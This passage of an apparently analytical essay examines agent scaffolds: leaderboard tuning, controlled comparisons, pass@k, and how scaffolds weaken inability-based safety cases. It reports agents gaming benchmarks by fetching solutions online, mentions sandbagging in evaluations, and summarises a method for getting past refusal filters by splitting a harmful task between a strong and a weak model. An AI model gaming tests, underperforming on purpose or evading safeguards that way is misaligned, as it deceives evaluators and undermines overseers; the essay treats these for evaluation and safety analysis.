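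Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, recommends much the same habit to programmers generally. If an agent does not know a convention, the programmer adds a rule. If it runs a destructive command, the programmer adds a hook that blocks such commands, and if it gets lost in a 40-step task, the programmer separates planning from execution. Each addition has a clear reason at the time. But programmers usually don't notice when a rule has stopped being useful, as they would a new failure, so they will tend to add more than they remove.

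### Leaderboards and tuned scaffolds

Public rankings give developers another reason to work on scaffolds. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks in areas such as debugging, machine learning and biology. Its leaderboard ranks pairs of agent and model, so a company can rise without a new model. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how LangChain raised its coding agent's score on version 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% while keeping the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex. The agent solved about 12 more of the 89 tasks and moved from just outside the top 30 to the top five.

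LangChain's engineers used other agents to analyse records of failed runs, and then changed the scaffold. In the most common failure, the agent wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided it looked right and stopped. The engineers added instructions to plan, build, test and fix, along with software that intercepts the agent when it tries to finish and reminds it to check its work against the task. They also added software that lists the available folders and programs at the start. Some runs had contained ten or more small variations on one broken idea, so the engineers added a counter that tracks edits to each file and suggests a different approach after a set number.

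Most of these changes would probably help with ordinary programming, but some are specific to the test. The scaffold warns the agent when time is running out, because Terminal-Bench has strict limits, and the prompt mentions that automated tests will measure the result. When the agent used the highest reasoning setting throughout, it often ran out of time and scored 53.9%, compared with 63.6% at the next setting down. LangChain's final version used the highest setting only for planning and final checks. *Benchmarks as Software* attributes much of the difference between other scaffolds on this benchmark to time limits as well. It found that a gap of up to 29.9 points closed when agents had a larger budget.

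LangChain tuned its scaffold on failures from the same 89 tasks that produced the final score. Trivedy acknowledges that changes fitted too closely to one task can make an agent worse at others, but reports no results on new tasks. The 13.7-point gain may therefore overstate how much the same changes would help on other tasks.

Trivedy also tested Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of this scaffold. It scored 59.6%, and Trivedy attributes the lower score to the lack of similar tuning for Claude. A vendor's own scaffold is not necessarily the best one for its model on a given test. Osmani points out that Opus 4.6 scored far lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Claude Code than in a custom scaffold. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists Opus 4.7 at 69.7% in Claude Code and 66.1% in the benchmark team's own agent, with overlapping margins of error. Vendors have an incentive to publish the combination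 of model and scaffold that scores highest, though readers cannot tell from the scores alone how often they do so.

Competition for leaderboard places has also made the rankings harder to trust. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* reports that agents most often exploited the benchmark by finding solutions on the internet. It distinguishes this from cheating by the people who submit agents, such as altering the benchmark or giving an agent information about specific tasks. The organisers announced that an AI judge would examine every successful attempt in a submission. A member of their team ran the evaluation for the entries on the version 2.1 leaderboard.

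Better scores do not require a large scaffold, however. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 49% on SWE-bench Verified, the standard bug-fixing test, with only Bash and a text editor as tools. LangChain's result is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-6 Astra had reached 87.4% in Codex by September 2026, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, though on a revised version of the benchmark with 28 repaired tasks. Trivedy had expected better models to make guardrails such as the edit counter unnecessary, but new additions can still raise leaderboard scores as long as some tasks remain unsolved.

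### Hosted agents, memory and connectors

Companies also build scaffolding as a product. Anthropic's Managed Agents service runs the agent loop on the company's servers, so customers don't have to build one. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains how Anthropic changed the design. At first, the loop, the session record and the files all shared one container, an isolated environment for running software. If the container failed, the session was lost. Customers who wanted Claude to work inside their own private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the scaffold themselves. Every session also had to wait for a container to start, even if it never ran any code.

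Anthropic split the system into three parts: the loop that calls the model, the sandbox where code runs, and a permanent log of the session. The loop now handles a failed sandbox like any other failed tool call, and a new loop can resume from the log. The typical wait for the first output fell by about 60%, and the longest waits fell by more than 90%. The split also keeps credentials away from code that the model writes.

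Anthropic added this extra machinery partly because models had improved. It had started with one container because earlier models could not manage several working environments at once. Newer models could, so the single container now limited them. The company designed the new interfaces to outlast any particular scaffold, including its own current ones. A developer can replace the loop inside such a system fairly easily, but the system itself adds another layer around the loop.

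Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) gives the commercial reasoning more directly. Customers need hosting, stored sessions, access to their data and records of what the agent did, and few gain a competitive advantage from maintaining a scaffold. The article's example is context anxiety. A customer who had built context resets for Sonnet 4.5 would have been paying for useless work after moving to Opus 4.5. With a hosted service, Anthropic updates the scaffold instead, so the speed at which scaffolds go out of date has become a reason to sell one.

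Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, thinks a programmer could build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a data file. Osmani thinks most of what Google and Anthropic sell is the work of making such an agent recoverable, secure and observable at scale. A more capable model would still need this work, because its code would have to run somewhere and customers would want to know what it did.

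Memory is another selling point. In May 2026 Anthropic added "dreaming" to Managed Agents, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported. This scheduled process reviews past sessions and stored notes, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and revises the notes for future use. Most leading vendors were introducing memory features by then, according to Red Hat's *From context to dreams* (2026). Red Hat, a software company with its own AI products, regards such features as a foundation for business use of AI. Anthropic also offers connectors to MCP servers inside a customer's private network.

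Anthropic's stated aims for these features are easier hosting, lower delay and better security. Customer retention is another plausible motive, but Anthropic does not give it as one, and it may be only a side effect. A company that keeps its agents' session histories, memories and credentials with one provider would have to move or rebuild them to leave. However, MCP is an open standard, customers of Managed Agents can run the sandboxes on their own infrastructure, and Codex can import a user's Claude Code sessions.

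### Training models inside the company's own scaffold

Model developers can also use a scaffold to improve the next model. Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer whom Willison (2026) quotes, wrote that Codex models "are trained in the presence of the harness". The models learn to use its tools, loop and compaction, and OpenAI then shapes the scaffold around how the models behave. Bolin, who leads the open-source side of Codex, told Turing Post that researchers and engineers develop the agent together. Bolin expects the model to dominate users' experience but still sees "a lot of room for innovation in the harness".

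Anthropic's staff describe a similar exchange. Prabaker and Wilson said Anthropic released Claude Code early partly to learn how developers used the model and apply those lessons to later models. Wilson also described the cycle of scaffolding, training and removal that McAteer proposed. The experiments with generators and evaluators also helped Anthropic study how to improve models' autonomous behaviour in the later stages of training.

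Joint training could reduce or preserve scaffolding. A model that learns to plan may no longer need a planning layer. But a model that has practised with particular tools may work best when those tools stay available, which gives the developer a reason to keep them and puts outside scaffolds at a disadvantage. There are some documented examples of scaffolding shrinking, such as the shorter prompts for recent models. The idea that joint training preserves scaffolding is an inference from how the companies train their models, and neither company presents it as a goal.

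Companies that use someone else's model have to adapt to its behavior. Cognition, the maker of Devin, described rebuilding the agent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because of how that model managed its own context window. New models therefore require some scaffold changes even when they make older parts unnecessary.

### Comparing the causes

Model weakness and harder tasks are easy to confuse because both lead developers to add checks. If model weakness is the reason, a better model should need fewer checks on the same task. *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026) reports that on one programming job, extra specifications and tests raised the cheaper GPT-6 Luna from three successes to ten. They made GPT-6 Sol about seven times as expensive with no gain, since it already succeeded in all ten runs without them. This fits model weakness. Rajasekaran's evaluator fits both causes, since Opus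 4.6 no longer needed it for some work but still benefited from it on more ambitious builds.

Security needs are different, because a stronger agent can also do more damage. Anthropic recommends separate tools for actions that are hard to reverse, so that the scaffold can detect them and ask the user first. A general Bash tool gives the scaffold only a line of text from which to identify the action. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* likewise presents scaffolds as a way to keep frontier models under control when using them for cyber defence.

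The table shows what each cause predicts and how well the record supports it. "Documented" means developers have described the cause themselves, which is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

| Cause | What it predicts | Fit with the record | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weakness | Developers remove a layer once models stop making the mistake it corrects | Good for context resets, sprints and much prompt text. Poor for compaction, which remained after developers trained models to use it | Documented |
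| Harder tasks | As models improve, people give them longer tasks, and layers shift to the new limits | Good. Evaluators still help on difficult builds, and newer models created demand for several working environments | Documented, with few measurements |
| Leaderboards | Scaffolds gain parts that suit a test, including its time limits | Good for LangChain's agent. Weak as an explanation of size, because small scaffolds can also score well | Documented in one case, otherwise inferred |
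| Product plans | Hosting, memory and connectors grow even as models improve | Good. Developers expanded all three in 2026 | Hosting and upkeep documented, customer retention inferred |
| Security needs | Permissions, sandboxes and logs stay or grow as agents become more capable | Mixed. Codex and Claude Code have extensive controls, but four of the eleven agents in the July 2026 comparison had no sandbox of their own | Documented |
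| Difficulty of removal | Layers outlast their purpose, and large cuts cause unexpected losses | Partial. Rajasekaran's first simplification failed, but Anthropic later cut over 80% of a system prompt with no measurable loss on its coding tests | Documented in one case, otherwise inferred |

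## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the scaffold

LangChain tuned its scaffold on the same tasks that produced its final score, so its leaderboard gain is hard to generalise. A controlled comparison runs one model on the same tasks in two or more scaffolds, so differences between models cannot explain the result. Researchers published many such comparisons in 2026. Some found no detectable difference between scaffolds, while others found gaps of more than 25 points. In most of these comparisons, even the simplest scaffold has an agent loop and a tool for running commands, so the results show how much the choice of scaffold matters, not what the model could do without one.

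### Separating a scaffold's effect from chance

An agent may succeed at a task once and fail it the next time, even if nothing has changed. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared switching scaffolds with rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed a median of 13% of outcomes, from success to failure or the reverse. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%.

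Many of these changes cancelled out, so overall success rates moved less. Four of the models also ran on a larger set of up to 445 tasks. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on that set, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 percentage points. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent about 800, but the extra text made no visible difference to these results.

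Some model-scaffold pairings did produce real gaps. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, probably because it does not ask a model to continue when a response hits its length limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks. A scaffold ranking based on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

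Experiments with few tasks often miss real differences. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Detecting a 5-point difference 80% of the time would take about 445 tasks. Several of the other comparisons used between 50 and 100 tasks.

In February 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, used a different measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR compared Claude Code with a simple ReAct loop for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in which several subagents propose each action and others rate the proposals. To estimate the role of chance, METR recalculated the time horizons on bootstrap samples, which are drawn at random from the original results. Claude Code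 had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of the samples, so it and ReAct were about even. Codex had the longer time horizon in 14.5%, so Triframe usually led, though not by a statistically significant margin.

METR's test may understate what the commercial scaffolds can do. Their developers mostly expect a user to be present, and GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help when no user was there. METR also tested GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI trained for this scaffold. Token limits probably don't explain the results, because quadrupling the token budget barely changed Claude Code's result. Both models METR tested are now several generations old.

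Scaffolds seem to differ more in how many tokens they use than in how often they succeed. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each. Success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, and most of the differences could easily be due to chance. With one of the models, tokens per solved task ranged from 28,000 in Goose to 1.1 million in OpenCode, about 40 times as many.

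The factor of 40 is probably too high. By these figures, Goose used about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for a scaffold that has to resend its instructions and history each time. Vats and Golev list differences in how scaffolds count tokens as one likely cause. Liu and Han priced each model's tokens from a single price list and found a smaller range. The most expensive scaffold cost between 1.03 and 4 times as much as the cheapest.

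### Where the large gaps come from

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that among frontier models of similar strength, the scaffold often affects performance on long tasks more than the model does. It collects published cases in which the same model scored differently in different scaffolds. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder bug-fixing test than SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, Grok 4 scored 58.6% in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in the scaffold of its developer, xAI. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% in the same two scaffolds.

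These cases show that large gaps occur, but not how common they are. Some come from companies reporting on their own products, and a collection of striking cases will leave out comparisons that found no difference. The 34-point gaps come from comparing a scaffold built for fixing bugs with one built for general use, so they partly measure how poorly a scaffold can fit a task.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing three models in three scaffolds on 100 bug-fixing tasks. Moving from the simplest scaffold to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while the best and worst models within any one scaffold were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. The design favours this result, however, because the team chose models with similar leaderboard scores, and its simplest scaffold had no context compression, no retries after failed tool calls and no checks on the agent's work. With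 three models of very different strength in three competent scaffolds, the choice of model could easily matter more than the choice of scaffold.

Another large gap, of 28 points, comes from Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, who wrote down the predictions and methods in advance. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that may require browsing, reading files and calculating. Starace gave 139 of them to five models, three times each, in three scaffolds:

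- a simple ReAct loop
- a team consisting of a planner, an actor and a rater who reviews progress
- a planner that writes a plan for a separate executor to follow

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in the simple loop and 84% with the three-role team.

A software fault involving Anthropic's web-fetching tool stopped many Opus runs in the two structured scaffolds. The gap is 28 points if those runs are left out and 14 points if they count as wrong answers. Neither figure is a clean comparison, because the fault affected only runs that fetched web pages, and the questions in those runs may not be typical. Starace completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty are missing some runs.

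The simple loop also had different tools from the other scaffolds, with a full browser instead of their web search tool and without their text editor. The gap for Opus therefore reflects tools as well as structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview allows a cleaner comparison between two scaffolds with identical tools. It scored 86% with the planner and executor and 75% with the three-role team, so structure alone can change a score by about 11 points, at least for one model on these questions.

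### Which parts help

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to find out which parts of a scaffold matter. They tested each version on the 200 tasks of ProgramBench, in which an agent must write a program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. The agent can run the existing program to see what it does. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, compared with plain mini-SWE-agent.

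| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| With tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| With subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| With context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| With all the added components | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| OpenCode | +8.80 | +7.34 |
| Claude Code | +9.45 | +7.62 |

Planning lists gave small gains, and subagents with general roles such as "architecture design" lowered the scores. The useful subagents had narrower jobs, such as studying how the original program behaves or comparing its output with the copy's. In one task, plain mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times without covering its main functions, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. The full version ran the original 43 times, and its copy passed 68%. In another task, mini-SWE-agent ran the original only three times before writing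 its copy, while the full version ran it 45 times and did better.

A few components thus account for most of the advantage of two much larger products. But their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects, and a developer who tested only the finished scaffold would not have noticed that one component was harmful by itself.

Context compression lowered scores because it removed requirements and other details that the agent needed later. A related technique helped in *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026). Lewis's scaffold shortened older tool results as the context filled up and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled, which raised the number of fully solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. But Lewis's model had a context window of only 20,480 tokens, while Hu and colleagues allowed 350,000 tokens before compression began. Shortening old text probably helps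 when the window is too small to hold everything and does harm when the text would have fitted.

Adding tools can also make agents perform worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on 58 chains of successive requests to change the same code, and no richer scaffold completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent. Most differences were small or uncertain, but GLM-5.3-Flash's completion rate was 29 percentage points lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent. It also broke working code more often in the richer scaffolds, at rates of 36% to 62%, compared with 26% in mini-SWE-agent.

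New releases of a scaffold do not necessarily improve it. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code with the same model. Each release attempted 50 bug-fixing tasks twice. The success rate varied between 23% and 39% with no significant trend, while tokens per task rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 in the early releases to 668,000 in the latest. One version, released a day after its predecessor, used 52% more tokens and solved the same share of tasks.

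The later releases sent slightly longer instructions and took 18% more turns, and the costs compounded because each turn resends the history. With only 50 tasks, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. It also didn't test whether the scaffold's features help with other work or with newer models. Still, it is direct evidence that a scaffold can grow for months without making its model any better at a standard test.

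### Reliability and reach

Two scaffolds can have the same average score but differ in how many tasks the model can solve with repeated attempts. Suppose a test has two tasks. In scaffold A, the model solves each task half the time. In scaffold B, it always solves the first and never the second. Both average 50%, but after ten attempts at each task, the model will almost certainly have solved both in A and only one in B.

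A measure called pass@k captures this difference. It is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. If a system solved a task in c of n recorded runs, the estimate for that task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random were all failures. With 2 successes in 10 runs, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

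In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) used pass@k to test whether a better scaffold makes a model more reliable on tasks it could already solve or lets it solve new ones. They had Claude Opus 5 repeatedly rewrite a smaller model's scaffold, then ran the old and new scaffolds 64 or 128 times on each task.

On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges from the facts of a case, the new scaffold mostly made GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, more reliable on tasks it could already solve. Its average accuracy rose from 18.9% to 44.0%, and 21.0 of those 25.1 points came from tasks it had solved at least once in the old scaffold. Of the 100 tasks, the model solved seven in the new scaffold that it had never solved in the old one, but failed to solve four that it had, so the number solved at least once rose only from 53 to 56. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B,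 running in the old scaffold, was less accurate on a single attempt (28.0%) than the smaller model in the new one, but it solved 60 tasks within 64 attempts.

The result was different for a question from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several pages. The answer depended on who produced the film *Blow Out*. After its first search, the old scaffold searched for the original question again, and in 128 runs it never gave the model the page about the producer, George Litto. With the same model, the new scaffold searched for the name it had just identified. It reached the page in 125 of 128 runs and gave the right answer in 122.

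A new scaffold is more likely to extend a model's reach when the agent can act on its surroundings, because the scaffold can then change what the model finds out by searching or using software. On a task like LawBench, it can only rearrange a fixed set of information. Even when agents could act, the hardest tasks improved less. On the hard HotpotQA questions, the model solved 70.7% within 128 attempts in the old scaffold and at most 73.2% in the new ones, while a model four times as large reached 78.0% in the old scaffold. On hard tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications, new scaffolds raised reach from 82.5% to as much as 92.1%, but the same model did equally well in the old scaffold with more reasoning effort.

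These experiments used fairly small models, and failing 128 times does not prove that a task is impossible. But the experiments show that an average score can be a poor guide to what a system could achieve with many attempts. The difference matters most when someone can check the results easily, as a programmer can by running tests, because a single success is then enough.

### Why the studies disagree

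The main comparisons used different tasks and started from scaffolds of very different quality.

| Study | Tasks | Simplest scaffold | Difference for the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han | Mostly bug fixing | mini-SWE-agent | Mostly within 5 points, up to 14 |
| METR | Software and other tasks of varied length | ReAct loop | Not significant |
| Vats and Golev | Command-line work | Goose, a full product | 0 to 8 points |
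| Hu and colleagues | Writing whole programs | mini-SWE-agent | 7 to 9 points for the two strongest models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Bug fixing | Loop without retries or checks | 8.5 to 13 points |
| Starace | General questions | ReAct loop with different tools | 3 to 28 points |

Bug fixing follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes only a few files. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained models specifically for it, which would leave less for a scaffold to add. Writing a program from scratch or answering an open-ended question gives the agent more ways to go wrong.

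A weak baseline makes any alternative look good. Liu and Han give an extreme example from *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That gap reflects how well the researchers connected the scaffold more than how well its developers designed it. In the main comparison in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, the Hermes scaffold scored highest with all three models, so Liu and Han's finding that no scaffold wins consistently may not hold for every set of scaffolds.

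Tuning can exaggerate a gain in much the same way. Kim and colleagues tested the scaffold that had done so well on LawBench with three new sets of texts, and it scored 6 to 11 points below the original scaffold. One problem was a rule that let the model give several answers, which suited cases with several criminal charges but not bank enquiries that needed exactly one label. METR, by contrast, did not tune its scaffolds for any particular model family.

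Access to tools can change what a test measures. In early runs, Liu and Han let agents use the web, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the bug in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. If only one scaffold in a comparison had been able to reach the web, it would have shown a large but meaningless advantage.

Reasoning, the text a model writes to itself before it answers, may also affect how much a scaffold helps. Starace had planned to leave it on but turned it off to limit costs, and Hu and colleagues also ran every model without it. A scaffold with a separate planning step may help more when the model cannot plan in its reasoning. Liu and Han saw signs of this with one Qwen model. Turning reasoning off lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but did not lower it in Claude Code or OpenCode. Some of the largest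 benefits of structured scaffolds might therefore shrink with reasoning on, which is how people normally run these models.

Finally, a scaffold that makes more model calls has a larger budget unless researchers correct for it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) gave automatic scaffold search and simpler methods, such as repeated attempts, comparable budgets. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, scaffold search did not beat the simpler methods. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, adapting the scaffold to each task beat the alternative by 80%. A larger budget therefore doesn't always explain the whole gain from scaffolding, though it may on a familiar kind of benchmark.

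### Whether better models depend less on scaffolds

The evidence from bug fixing mostly suggests that scaffolds matter less as models improve. Hu and colleagues compared OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro, using five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models. OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With DeepSeek, the lead was small for the weakest model, larger for those in the middle and only 0.6 points for the strongest. Perhaps the weakest DeepSeek model couldn't use OpenCode's extra features and the strongest didn't need them.

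On more open-ended work, the pattern reversed. In ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. *Harness-Zero* (2026) found something similar with a scaffold in which a second copy of the model reviews each step before it is taken. On a chemistry test, this scaffold's advantage over one that relied on ordinary code grew with the model's ability. The weakest model's reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it looked at and did more harm than good. A better model can make this kind of scaffold more useful because it is also a better reviewer.

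Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Without the runs that hit the software fault, the gap on the easier questions shrank as predicted, from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest of the three Anthropic models, to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the prediction failed. If the faulty runs count as wrong answers, those gaps become 20, 10 and 14 points, and the failure is less clear because the weakest model has the largest gap. GPT-5.5, another frontier model, had gaps of only 4 and 6 points. These results are good evidence against a general rule that scaffold effects shrink as models get stronger, but weak evidence that they grow.

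Gains measured in percentage points can also mislead. Suppose a scaffold prevents half of a model's failures. A model that succeeds 60% of the time gains 20 points, and one that succeeds 94% of the time gains only 3, although the scaffold is just as effective for both. Near a 0% success rate, the gap between scaffolds can instead seem to grow as models improve, because a model too weak to follow any scaffold's instructions fails in all of them. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran into such problems when they tested five scaffolds with small models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. They concluded that their data could not settle whether the scaffold's effect grew or shrank with model size.

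Zhang and colleagues argue that better models will still need scaffolds. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it receives only the information the scaffold provides and can correct itself only if the scaffold returns the results of its actions. This is a sound argument for having an agent loop but a much weaker one for a large scaffold, because mini-SWE-agent also returns every command's output to the model, and Opus 5.5 did about as well in it as in Claude Code.

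It is therefore reasonable to claim that scaffolds matter less as models improve when a strong model already has a sound loop and a familiar kind of task. The experiments do not support extending that claim to long, open-ended work, where two of the studies found that stronger models gained more from scaffolds. The evidence for this opposite trend is also thin, because much of it comes from models running without reasoning. A small gap between two scaffolds on bug fixing is not enough to infer how much a third would add on a different task. A scaffold that finds a page the model could never reach before, as in the *Blow Out* question, can take the same model from consistent failure to near-certain success.

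## Where a safety argument depends on the scaffold

If finding the page about *Blow Out*'s producer had been a dangerous task, 128 failures with the old scaffold would have looked like strong evidence that the model could not do it. With a better search step, the same model nearly always succeeded. The original test results would have been accurate but would have led to the wrong conclusion about what people could do with the model. Other kinds of safety argument each rely on a different claim about the software around the model, so they fail in other ways when that software changes.

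### Inability arguments and untested scaffolds

An inability argument has to cover everything people could realistically do with a model, but testers can try only a few scaffolds. Clymer and colleagues say the argument should even cover a model running on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power.

Let p(s) be the model's success rate at a dangerous task in scaffold s, and let D be the success rate that counts as dangerous. T is the set of scaffolds that the testers tried, and R is the set that people could realistically build and use while the model is available. Testing can show that

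max{p(s) : s in T} < D

but the argument needs

max{p(s) : s in R} < D.

People could also use every scaffold that the testers tried, so the maximum over R is at least as high as the maximum over T. If programmers then invent new scaffolds, R grows into a larger set R′. The best scaffold in R is still in R′, so the maximum over R′ cannot be lower, and it is higher if any new scaffold does better than that one.

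This is true even if a particular product gets no better. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found no trend in success across 35 releases of Qwen Code, but users could have gone back to whichever release worked best. The maximum can fall only if people lose access to a scaffold or the model changes. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can lower the maximum, for instance by blocking certain uses, but it can't do so once it has published the model's weights.

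Suppose a developer sets the danger line at a 50% success rate and measures 30%. A scaffold that adds 28 points, the larger of Starace's two estimates for Claude Opus 4.7 on hard questions, would raise the rate to 58%, above the line. The smaller estimate, 14 points, would raise it only to 44%. The conclusion therefore depends on which estimate the developer uses, and both come from an experiment that did not involve dangerous tasks.

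Adding percentage points is also a simplification. By the larger estimate, the better scaffold removed about 64% of Opus's failures. If a scaffold removed the same share of failures on the dangerous task, the failure rate would fall from 70% to about 25%, leaving a success rate of about 75%. A margin in percentage points is hard to interpret without some idea of how gains on one task carry over to another.

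A scaffold can push a model over the threshold just by retrying. If the model has an independent 30% chance of success on every attempt at every task, at least one of two attempts succeeds 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time. An inability argument therefore needs pass@k results as well as an average success rate.

### The elicitation premise in a cyber safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is unable to give cyberattackers unacceptable help. The template breaks that claim into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For each scenario, the developer chooses stand-in tasks, such as finding a string of text hidden in a computer system, and sets a threshold. In the main example, the model must not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

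The premise about scaffolds is near the bottom of the structure, where the template claims that the testers did not under-elicit the model. This claim could be false because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. The template assumes, without supporting evidence, that these are the only important possibilities.

The attacker in the scenario determines how hard the testers should try. To meet the most demanding standard, they add tools and scaffolds, train the model further on relevant data, and keep revising until the remaining failures look genuine and further work brings diminishing returns. They also watch agent leaderboards and code-sharing sites to see how other people improve similar models. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is incomplete, since some people have reasons to keep their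 improvements secret. They respond by setting conservative thresholds, so the template also relies on a margin.

Diminishing returns show only that a team has run out of improvements of the kinds it was trying. A team could have reworded the final instruction in the *Blow Out* scaffold a hundred times, seen the results level off, and never changed what the second search looked for. Matching the team's effort to the attacker's skill is risky too, because a non-expert can download a scaffold that an expert has published. Goemans and colleagues present the template as a proof of concept and do not use it to assess a real model.

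### Early estimates and the safety buffer

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much a finished model can still improve. It reviewed techniques such as tool use, prompting, scaffolding and light additional training, and converted their gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computing power C performs as well with a technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20.

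Davidson and colleagues' clearest estimate for a scaffold concerns LATS, an agent that explores a tree of possible actions and uses the results to choose where to look next. On a programming test, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a simple prompt containing a few examples. They estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much computing power to train, so LATS improved performance by more than a tenfold increase in training computing power would have. However, LATS used about 80 times as much computing power per problem.

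These estimates are rough and now concern very old models. The researchers who produced them had reason to choose tests that suited their techniques, and gains from several techniques probably do not multiply. The unit also cannot be applied to many agent tasks. A bare model cannot browse the web or run code however much training it has had, so there is no C′ to compare with. A bare model's failure at such a task is little evidence of what the same model could do with tools.

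Davidson and colleagues concluded that testers should use the best enhancements available and that developers should treat the resulting score as a lower limit on what the model can do. They therefore proposed a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, for example, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

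A buffer is large enough if the best scaffold that appears during the period adds less than the distance between the measured score and D, so the developer has to forecast that gain. The sample case from Buhl and colleagues allows for one year of expected progress, which is too little if progress is faster than expected. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead monitoring progress in scaffolding and withdrawing the model if it becomes dangerous. That works only if the developer has kept the weights secure, because nobody can recall a model that other people have copied.

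### Safeguard arguments and combinations of safe parts

A filter that blocks harmful requests works only if it can recognise the harmful task in what it receives. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows how an attacker can get around such a filter. Many harmful tasks contain a difficult part that is harmless on its own and an easy part that is plainly harmful. The attacker gives the difficult part to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy part to a weaker model that does not. The capable model never produces anything harmful, so improving its refusals would not help.

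In the most striking case, the pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model exceeded about 3% alone. The advantage was smaller with some other weak models, one of which succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with the strongest partner. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and another model judged the results, but the experiment is direct evidence that testing each model alone can miss a risk.

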